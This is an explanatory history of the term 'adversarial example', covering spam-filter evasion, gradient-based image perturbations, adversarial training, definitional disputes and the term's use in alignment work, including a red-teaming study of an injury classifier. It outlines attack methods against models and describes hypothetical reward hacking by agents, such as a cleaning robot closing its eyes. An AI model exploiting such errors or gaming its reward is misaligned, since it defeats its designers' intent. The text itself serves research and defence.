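# The term "adversarial example": its history, its senses and how its meaning changed

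## The coinage in 2013: tiny changes that fool an image classifier

An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a machine-learning model fail. The term dates from 2013. Researchers, most of them at Google or New York University, had found that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it, even though the network had recognised the original.

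Over the following decade, the term spread well beyond photographs, to unaltered inputs and to text typed into language models. It now has two main senses. In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is an input that a model handled correctly until someone altered it, within a small fixed limit, to make the model get it wrong. In the broad sense, it is any input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it started from a normal one. A model can be safe from the first kind and still vulnerable to the second, so it matters which sense a writer means.

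A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an input whose right label is known. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the classifier's internal numbers, called weights. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. One can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to nudge each pixel to increase the loss.

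### Spam filters came first

People were deliberately fooling classifiers long before 2013, mostly to sell things. Security researchers use the term "evasion attack" for altering an input at test time so that a trained model misjudges it, and their standard example was spam.

At the MIT Spam Conference in 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented an improvement on the old trick of padding a message with random words. According to Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, he studied one filter and identified the words that would make it classify a spam message as legitimate. Wittel and Wu tried a simpler version, padding a short spam message with common English words. With 100 added words, the filter SpamBayes passed 943 of 1,000 messages as legitimate. A second filter, CRM114, passed none. Lowd and Meek named the general technique in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical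 Spam Filters*. Success depended a good deal on the filter. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek found random or common words ineffective against a naive Bayes filter, which scores a message by adding up the evidence from each word.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled the contest between a spammer and a spam filter as a game. Every change to an email costs the spammer something, because a garbled advertisement sells less, but getting past the filter earns something. The spammer's best move is the cheapest set of changes that gets the email through, as long as it costs less than the gain. Dalvi and colleagues called the result the "minimum cost camouflage". The problem that made adversarial examples famous nine years later is very nearly the same, with visual distance in place of cost.

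Their spammer knew everything about the filter, unlike real spammers. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and let the spammer send test messages to see which ones the filter blocked. They tried this against two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Disguising a message took a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 test messages against one filter, and 10 word changes and 119,000 test messages against the other.

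These were linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and for a while it seemed that nonlinear ones might resist attack. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, quotes a 2013 study of a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files in which the most aggressive evasion succeeded on 0.025% of files. The researchers credited the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio's group suspected that the study had used the wrong attack and that the gradient would provide a better one.

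It did. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which came out in 2013 although the copy now online dates from 2017, start from a malicious sample x⁰ and a classifier score g that is high for malicious inputs. They then follow the gradient downhill to

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures how far the altered sample has moved and d_max is the most the attacker may change. They also spelled out what the attacker wants, knows and can alter, which security people call a threat model. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the attack got a "3" classified as a "7" while the image bore only a weak resemblance to a 7. For PDF malware, where an attacker can easily add content but not remove it, 5 to 10 added keywords were enough to get past a linear detector almost every time. Neural networks looked tougher at first. Their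 scores were so flat in places that the gradient gave no direction at all, and the attack worked much better once Biggio and colleagues added a second term that pulled samples towards known legitimate files.

Biggio and Roli fairly object to what they call the "primary misconception" about the field, that it began in 2014, the year they give for the deep-learning work. They argue that the spam messages of 2004 were the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They have a stake in this, since some of the neglected work is their own, but the record supports them on the method. The deep-learning researchers added the name and a much stranger finding.

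### The paper that named them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* in December 2013. Biggio and Roli describe them as trying to interpret what deep networks had learned, by looking for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They were not studying security. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. The paper coins the term in passing: "We term the so perturbed examples 'adversarial examples'."

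Formally, let f be the classifier, x an image whose m pixel values run from 0 to 1, and l some label other than the one f gives to x. The task is to find the smallest perturbation r, meaning the change added to the original input:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is ordinary straight-line distance, the first condition requires the classifier to give the wrong label, and the second keeps the result a valid image. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it by minimising c|r| + loss(x + r, l), a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and searching over the weight c.

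The method worked on every sample the researchers tried, in every network they studied. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a random selection of photographs as ostriches, with an average distortion over 64 examples of 0.0065. If that figure is a root-mean-square change per pixel, as it is for the digits elsewhere in the paper, it equals less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

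Even more surprisingly, the altered images often fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The table gives each classifier's error on unaltered images, on images altered to fool a small network called 100-100-10, and on images with random noise larger than those alterations. The network is named after the number of units in its layers.

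| Classifier tested | Ordinary training images | Images made to fool 100-100-10 (distortion 0.058) | Random noise (distortion 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 28.9% | 5.0% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 13.7% | 10.1% |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 21.2% | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| 100-100-10 network | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 200-200-10 network | 0% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Autoencoder-based network | 0.57% | 2% | 0.8% |

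(Weight decay is a penalty that keeps weights small.) The altered images transfer to some models but not all. Error in the first linear classifier roughly quadruples, and the larger network's error rises from zero to 6.6%. The third linear classifier has 21.1% error, but it does no worse than on unaltered digits, so that figure is not evidence of transfer. A separate test showed that the effect was not just an accident of one training run. Images made for one network, with their distortion magnified to 0.1, caused 43% error in a network trained on entirely different digits, while random noise of the same size caused 2.7%.

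Szegedy and colleagues identify no adversary in their paper, which does not contain the words "attacker", "attack" or "adversary". Their nearest comparison is with hard-negative mining, a training technique that seeks out the examples a model gets most wrong, and in their discussion they switch to the phrase "adversarial negatives". In the paper, "adversarial" seems to describe a worst-case search by an optimisation algorithm, and the security reading came from elsewhere.

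The term came from Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's seven authors, who was then at the University of Montreal. "I personally coined the term", Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the text of a lecture. In the same lecture, he argued for a broader definition than the original. He described the two discoveries as concurrent but noted that Biggio's group had published first. His earliest written record of Szegedy's work, he said, was an email from 2012.

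### Why so small a change can do so much

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets, scattered through the space of images as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for a much simpler explanation, which is that networks are too linear.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input changes by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If every weight has size 0.01 and every input changes by 0.01, which is about 1% of the brightness range, the output rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. If the signs are chosen at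 random instead, the changes mostly cancel. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of n, which is about 388 here, and comes to about 0.04. Matching the signs to the weights therefore makes the shift nearly 400 times as large, even though each input changes by the same amount in both cases.

This explains why a classifier's accuracy on images with random noise is a poor guide to its vulnerability to adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of digits that a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% of them right.

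For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues pretended that the loss J was linear near the image and took one step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the right label, and ∇ₓJ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. They named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation instead of a long search. The field's most famous picture, made with this method, shows a photograph of a panda, a square of what looks like coloured static, and the sum of the two. The sum looks like the same panda, but the classifier GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. The ε was 0.007, roughly the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can record. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses a panda to introduce the idea and keeps the narrow definition.

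The linear account also explains transfer. If a change fools a model because of its direction rather than the exact point it reaches, then two models with similar weights will share many of the same weaknesses. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Averaging the outputs of twelve networks barely helped, leaving a 91.1% error rate on altered digits, so the errors did not come from the quirks of individual networks.

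*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted". It has not held up so well since, at least for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly around a given image and found that the path to the adversarial image crosses many separate linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The arithmetic is still correct for a truly linear model, and the fast gradient sign method does work on deep networks, but its success there is weaker evidence for the linear explanation than it first appeared.

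The 2014 paper's fixed limit on the size of the change proved more durable. Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that works. Goodfellow and colleagues set a maximum size in advance, as Biggio's group had done with d_max, and asked what damage a change within that limit could do. Such a limit is called a norm bound, and theirs was on the max norm, ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, so no single value in the perturbation η may exceed ε in absolute value. With a norm bound, the narrow sense can be defined exactly. For a correctly classified input x with label y, an adversarial example is any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

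The choice of norm affects both how an altered image looks and whether the limit rules out a change of digit. Biggio and Roli note that limits on straight-line distance or on the max norm produce a faint blur over the whole image, while a limit on the sum of all changes produces a few badly altered pixels, like salt and pepper. Goodfellow's 2018 lecture gives an example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A "4" with random noise added lies 4.8 from the original in straight-line distance, but a "4" and a "9" in the collection are only 2.83 apart. A straight-line limit loose enough to admit the noisy 4 would therefore also admit a change of digit. In the max norm, the noisy 4 is only 0.3 from the original, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart. For Goodfellow, the purpose of the limit is to let researchers assume that an altered image keeps its original label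 without having someone check it, not to make the change invisible.

### Adversarial training, before and after it became a defence

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen because they make it fail. Researchers later applied the phrase to language models too. At first the method was mainly a way to improve a model's scores on ordinary tests, but most people now think of it as a defense.

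Szegedy and colleagues mixed a continually refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit classifier. Test error on normal digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone and about 1.3% using dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. Surprisingly, in light of later work, error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers.

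The fast gradient sign method made the idea cheap. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the loss on clean images and the loss on altered ones, and a large network's average error on normal digits came down to 0.78%, from 1.14% without adversarial training. They measured resistance as well. Error on altered digits dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network remained highly confident in the mistakes it still made. (Generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, are a different thing: two models trained against each other so that one learns to produce realistic data.)

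Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made resistance the whole purpose. They first fix a set S of allowed perturbations, such as every change within a max-norm limit, and then look for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the perturbation δ that gives the highest loss L on a given image. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data (the E). Mądry and colleagues trace the form to the statistician Abraham Wald. The form is attractive because if the worst-case loss is low for an image, no perturbation in S will fool the network on it, whatever search method an attacker uses.

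Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient-sign steps and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. For a handful of images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points and reached almost the same loss each time, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. This is good evidence, but it isn't the guarantee that computing the maximum exactly would give. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of digits and 46% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

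After this, adversarial training no longer served both of its purposes together. Goodfellow observed that by 2018 the strongest defences tended to lower accuracy on clean images, which the first adversarial training had improved. The adversary had also changed, from a search procedure that exposed blind spots to an opponent with a defined set of moves.

Four questions help to sort out the senses that came later.

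1. What input does one start from? Szegedy and colleagues began with a correctly classified photograph, and the spammer with an advertisement.
2. What changes may one make? The answer might be a norm bound, a budget of words, or anything that leaves a PDF file working.
3. What counts as failure? It can be any wrong label, or one particular wrong label, such as "ostrich" or "legitimate".
4. Who or what is the adversary? It may be a person with something to gain, or only an algorithm looking for the worst case.

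## From small changes to any input meant to cause a mistake, 2014 to 2019

In February 2017, Goodfellow and five co-authors defined "adversarial example" without requiring a small change to an input. OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* applied the term to any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The examples in the post still started from normal inputs. They included the panda, a printed photograph of a washing machine that a classifier mistook for a safe, and a stop sign that an attacker might alter with stickers or paint.

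In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow acknowledged that the field had no generally accepted definition and that usage had changed over time. Having coined the term, he felt "somewhat within my rights to push a definition", and he added three clarifications to the definition in the blog post. First, an adversarial example need not come from a small change to a clean input. Second, mistakes are judged against correct behaviour rather than people's answers, because people also make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. Third, an input still counts as an adversarial example if it fails to cause a mistake. Otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare defences.

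The second gloss had a practical motive. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) asked whether images designed to fool networks could also fool people, a question that makes no sense if people, by definition, classify adversarial examples correctly or cannot see the change. They showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Some pictures carried perturbations of up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, optimised to fool ten networks at once. Others carried the same kind of perturbation turned upside down, to check that poorer image quality alone did not explain any effect. The perturbations influenced people's choices.

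Elsayed and colleagues pointed out that an altered photograph may no longer be a picture of any real object, so its true class is hard to determine. They counted an altered image as misclassified if the model's label differed from the one people had given the original.

The old definition remained in use alongside the new one. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) states that no precise definition exists. Serban, Poll and Visser's survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), still treats small perturbations as the distinguishing feature of adversarial examples.

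### The charge of studying toy games

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and two colleagues (2018) adopted the broad definition and used it to criticise much of the field. They argued that papers on defending against small perturbations had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no specific security problem behind them. Well over fifty papers followed the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn image, may change it only within a norm bound, and wins if the model gets it wrong. Real attackers usually choose their own starting point, and many do not care whether their changes are visible.

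Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker may submit.

| Permitted input | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input, but only so that a person cannot tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter by cropping the picture |
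| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that looks or sounds real to a person | A television advertisement that secretly gives a voice assistant a command |
| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries the required content or still does its job | Spam, or malware that has to keep working |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

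Their main point is that the first row is empty. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and could not find a compelling one. Being subtle often helps, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one. The viewers of the pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with odd cropping. An attacker could put a bag over a stop sign, the favourite example in this literature, or knock it down, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

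They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get an ordinary input wrong. Many defences make this attack more likely to succeed because they lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow disagreed in a subsection of the same paper, arguing that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether they repeat and whether they transfer to other models. The fast gradient sign method picks out a tiny share of all possible images, yet most undefended models get those images wrong. Goodfellow's argument is stronger, since an attacker needs only one dependable error, however rare such errors are.

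The strongest evidence for the charge came from a test on handwritten digits. Mądry's digit classifier was meant to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and despite many attempts nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to see. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to find an error. The test used one small dataset, but the defence had looked strongest on that dataset.

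### The case for a toy problem

Goodfellow agreed that the norm-bounded game did not model real attacks. In his lecture he called it "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. The game is clear and hard to win, and it is easy to score because nobody has to check the labels of altered images. In a footnote to the paper with Gilmer, he added that work on small perturbations could reveal something basic about deep networks that later matters for security.

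He had hoped that a simple method would win the toy game and also do well on inputs that are harder to score. By his own account, this did not happen. The best results came from training directly on the quantity being measured, and the resulting defences did not work outside the norm bound. Norm bounds are still a good way to compare methods on one narrow task, but by 2018 the task had not produced the wider benefit that justified it. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, describes the task itself as largely unsolved.

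A fixed limit does let the designers of a defence state exactly what they claim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that if they claim it withstands changes of up to 1.5 in straight-line distance, an attack under some other limit is useful research but "not a break of the defense". By that rule, the background attack did not break Mądry's classifier, though it showed that the claim covered very little of what an attacker might do.

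In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) tried to make the broad sense measurable too, by proposing a contest in which a model must label any image as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers get full access to the model and may submit any picture. An attack succeeds if all the human judges agree that the picture plainly shows one of the two and the model confidently names the other. A single mistake of this kind breaks the defence, and the first defence to last 90 days wins the large prize. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers required 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary images. Without a norm bound, people have to judge each attack, so Brown and colleagues limited each team to ten attacks a day.

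The word "unrestricted" later took on a narrower meaning. *SCOOTER* (2025), which criticizes imprecise usage, defines an unrestricted adversarial example as an imperceptibly altered version of a reference image. This definition excludes most of what Brown and colleagues wanted to allow.

### Wrong compared with what?

Even researchers who agreed on small perturbations did not agree on what counts as success. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use. Let x be the original input, x′ a nearby altered one, h(x) the model's answer and c(x) the true answer. All three definitions look at the model's answer to the altered input, h(x′), but they compare it with different things:

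- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The model's answer differs from its answer to the original.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The model's answer differs from the true answer for the original.
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model's answer is wrong for the altered input itself.

Suppose inputs are numbers, the model answers "yes" from 0.5 upward, and the true answer is "yes" only from 0.6 upward. The model is then wrong between 0.5 and 0.6. Each of these three moves counts as an adversarial example under exactly one definition.

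| Move | Model's answer | True answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.49 | yes, then no | no, then no | Prediction change |
| 0.58 to 0.62 | yes, then yes | no, then yes | Corrupted instance |
| 0.62 to 0.58 | yes, then yes | yes, then no | Error region |

In the first two rows, the attack corrects the model's wrong answer. Only the third row ends in a mistake, which is what the 2017 definition is about. The first two definitions can even count a perfect model's correct response as a successful attack. If the model's threshold were also 0.6, for example, moving the input from 0.62 to 0.58 would rightly change its answer from yes to no.

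The definitions agree if the model was right about the original and the small change did not alter the true answer. Both assumptions are reasonable for a faintly altered photograph of a panda. Diochnos and colleagues recommended the error-region definition because the assumptions do not hold in general, and they showed how much the results can differ. Their example is a rule that answers "yes" only if every bit in a certain set is 1, applied to random strings of bits. An attacker must flip |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|) bits on average to change the prediction of a learned rule h that checks |h| bits. Producing an actual error takes at most 1 + min(|h|, |c|) flips on average, where |c| is the number of bits in the true rule. If the learned rule checks 100 bits and the true rule only 4, the first figure is 50 and the second is at most 5. Counting the flips needed to change the prediction therefore makes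 the model look at least ten times as robust as it is.

In practice, few people can use the recommended definition. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, note that researchers usually have no true labels for altered inputs, so they choose the corrupted-instance definition. The usual norm-bounded definition also takes the corrupted-instance approach when it compares the model's answer with the original label y. The choice of definition is still open. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews the same three definitions and describes prediction change as a common one.

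Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, produced real cases like the move from 0.62 to 0.58. They took a handwritten digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit after shifting and rotating it, and pushed the first image towards the second to change what a person would read without changing the model's answer. They called the results "invariance-based" adversarial examples. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the same as in Mądry's defence, 21% of attempts changed the label people gave. On those images, models trained to resist small changes gave the same label as people less than 5% of the time. When the attack could instead change a few pixels (about 26 on average) by any amount, 55% of attempts succeeded.

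This undermines the assumption that made the toy game easy to score. A change within the 0.3 limit can alter the digit, and a model that keeps the old label is then counted as robust when it is wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that making a model more robust to ordinary small perturbations made it less robust to changes that alter the digit. Jacobsen and colleagues still thought norm bounds were a useful benchmark, but they objected that one term covered several failures, possibly with different causes, and asked for a set of precise definitions.

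### Hard cases

Stickers on a stop sign nearly fit the narrow sense. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) started with a real sign and searched for one pattern that would fool a classifier from many distances and angles. They confined the pattern to a few patches that look like graffiti, printed it and stuck it on. The classifier misread the sign, as they intended, in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The attack alters an original, as the narrow sense requires, but the alteration is plain to see and has no small fixed limit. Because a camera could easily miss a tiny change, physical attacks tend to fall outside the narrow sense, though the broad sense covers them. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves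 and it only had to label signs, not find them in a street scene.

The idea of a small change doesn't work for text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a paragraph. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to the end of a passage without changing the question or its correct answer. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The model correctly answered John Elway, but it switched to Jeff Dean after Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback of that name who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

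Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. For that test, Jia and Liang tried several sentences on each model and kept the most damaging one. When they instead added one sentence chosen at random, the models averaged about 47%, while people's score fell from 92.6% to 89.2%. The second test compares models with people more fairly, because keeping the worst of several attempts also counts people's ordinary mistakes.

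Jia and Liang stress that reading models have the opposite weakness to image classifiers. Image classifiers react to changes that don't affect meaning, while reading models miss differences that do and accept a sentence merely because it shares words with the question. Jia and Liang still used the old term. Their examples fit its broad sense, but they fit the narrow sense only if requiring the right answer to stay the same can replace a numerical limit on the size of the change.

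It is less clear whether meaningless images count as adversarial examples, because they have no right answer. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such images by repeatedly making random changes and keeping those that raised a network's confidence. After fewer than 50 generations, a digit classifier identified the images as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence, though people could see no digit in them. They called these "fooling images" and presented them as a result related to adversarial examples, not as examples of them. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) also distinguished meaningless inputs from adversarial examples, calling them "rubbish class examples". One of their networks confidently misclassified random noise 98.35% of the time, so an attacker would hardly need to search for an input that fooled it.

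A fooling image counts as an adversarial example under the 2017 definition if a confident prediction on a nonsense image is a mistake, which seems reasonable. None of the three formal definitions covers fooling images well, because two require a true label for some input and the third requires an original input whose prediction the attacker changes. Brown and colleagues avoided the problem by admitting only unambiguous pictures to their contest.

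Goodfellow's test case was a photograph he took with his phone of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading vision model gave it a single tag, "material". His family could tell that it was fruit, and their best guess was apple. The tag was arguably more unhelpful than false, since a mesh bag is a material. The photograph has no clean original and no perturbation, so it is not an adversarial example in the narrow sense. Goodfellow counted it as one because he had deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. Gilmer and colleagues collected similar pictures that people had posted, which fooled an app called Not Hotdog. One showed a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

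*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) also dropped the requirement of intention and used the term for difficult photographs. The researchers downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist, where people post photographs of wildlife, and deleted every one that a standard network, ResNet-50, classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained. A second filter for variety left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of those by hand. The full collection has 7,500 images. ResNet-50's failure on them is uninformative because they were selected for it, but DenseNet-121, which wasn't used in the selection, scored only about 2%, against roughly 90% for people.

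Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 2017 definition and argue that someone may choose real-world images adversarially. This is a loose use of "designed", because the photographers had no model in mind and only the filter selected for mistakes. In that respect the collection resembles Gilmer's test set attack, carried out in bulk and in advance. It also directly tests whether defences against small perturbations help with other inputs that cause mistakes. Adversarial training, the best of those defences, lowered accuracy on these photographs.

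## Why alignment researchers adopted the term, 2016 to 2023

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Alignment researchers worried less about missed spam or misread stop signs than about a capable system that does well in testing and then does something nobody wanted. Adversarial examples gave them a small, repeatable case of a model that passes ordinary tests but still fails.

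In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn a high reward, a number meant to measure how well it does its job. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, and so can earn it by closing its eyes. The paper calls this reward hacking and lists several causes. One is that a reward for an abstract goal will probably need a neural network to judge success, and such networks "can be vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples". The network might give absurdly high rewards to some odd inputs, and an agent could exploit them.

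"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a problem that involves no outside attacker. The agent itself has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", because any error that raises the reward is worth exploiting. The paper suggests adversarial training as only a partial remedy, since adversarial counterexamples are just one form of reward hacking. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and this doesn't depend on a neural network making a mistake.

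OpenAI made a broader claim in its 2017 post, which has a section headed "Adversarial examples give us some traction on AI safety". The post argued that it would be hard to make agents much more intelligent than people behave as their designers intended, but that researchers could start with simple algorithms, which were already behaving in unintended ways. The connection is rather loose, because a classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon is not pursuing a goal. The 2016 argument is tighter because it describes how a model's error could become an agent's behaviour.

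### The case for worst-case performance

In early 2018 Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, argued that good average performance would not make powerful systems safe. If a system can do irreversible damage quickly, even one failure in a rare or unfamiliar situation may be unacceptable. Christiano cared mainly about malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, and much less about ordinary incompetence.

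Suppose that C(x, f(x)) equals 1 when a careful overseer would call the model's output f(x) catastrophic, and 0 otherwise. The goal is then

C(x, f(x)) = 0 for every input x

along with good average performance. The norm-bounded definition counts any wrong label as a failure, but only for inputs close to a normal one. Christiano's standard ignores most mistakes but applies to every possible input.

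Christiano saw three ways to prevent catastrophic failures: adversarial training, mathematical proof that no input causes one, and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. In adversarial training, the search for failures may miss some. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the tenth takes 17 minutes and the thirtieth takes 34 years, but a system in wide use might still encounter the thirtieth. Proof requires a formal definition of "catastrophic", which nobody can write. Christiano hoped that a combination might work, but he thought the difficulty of preventing catastrophic failures was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods could prove impossible.

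Others drew the same distinction. DeepMind (2019) contrasted average-case performance, which ordinary tests measure, with acceptable performance in the worst case. Evan Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, described the danger as a system that performs well in training but behaves "unacceptably" on some input.

One objection is that safety doesn't require anything so strict. FAR AI, a nonprofit research group, gives a toy example in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). A self-driving car's reward model gives +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for crashing, and, by mistake, +3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. An attacker with stickers can waste the passengers' time but can't make the car crash. This is a good argument against trying to remove every adversarial example, but the car still needs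 a worst-case guarantee about crashes, the kind Christiano wanted.

### Adversarial training with people doing the search

Christiano also proposed an experiment to try this out. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues ran it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. Injury to a character stood in for catastrophe, so the new sentence was not to introduce any. A classifier scored each proposed sentence, and the system kept drawing new ones until the classifier passed one. The failure that mattered was the classifier passing a sentence that introduced an injury.

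The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled excerpts, mostly harmless, taken from fan fiction with machine-written continuations. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and trained a new version after each:

- **By hand.** Contractors wrote passages that they believed described an injury, and could submit one if the classifier's score fell below 0.05. This gave 1,492 training examples.
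- **By paraphrase.** GPT-3, a language model, reworded those passages. People then labelled the versions that the classifier had missed, which is quicker than writing new ones. This gave 12,514.
- **With a tool.** Contractors rewrote passages on a screen that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This gave 4,904.

The highlighting was based on the gradient, which the fast gradient sign method uses to alter pixels. But here a person chose the words, and other people checked that the text still described an injury.

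Contractors without the tool took an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With the tool, they took 13 and 26 minutes. The remaining failures also seemed milder, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier. The worst of the ten for the original classifier mentioned a character's missing hand, and the worst for the final one was a scene in the afterlife implying that a character's father had died.

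The extra training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The first and last classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious excerpts. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to a very strict cut-off, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. Even so, readers rated the filtered stories almost as highly as the unfiltered ones.

In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told the podcast host Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". That seems fair, since Christiano's standard allows no failures. Doubling the time needed to find a failure is a real gain, but a contractor could still find one in under an hour, and the researchers, using their own tool, found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

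The meaning of "adversarial training" had changed by then. In Mądry's min-max version, a computer searches within a norm bound, and the correct label is assumed to stay the same. In Ziegler's version, contractors could write anything without altering an original, people had to decide the label each time, and only one kind of mistake counted. Both versions repeatedly find failures and train on them.

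### When the target is a reward model

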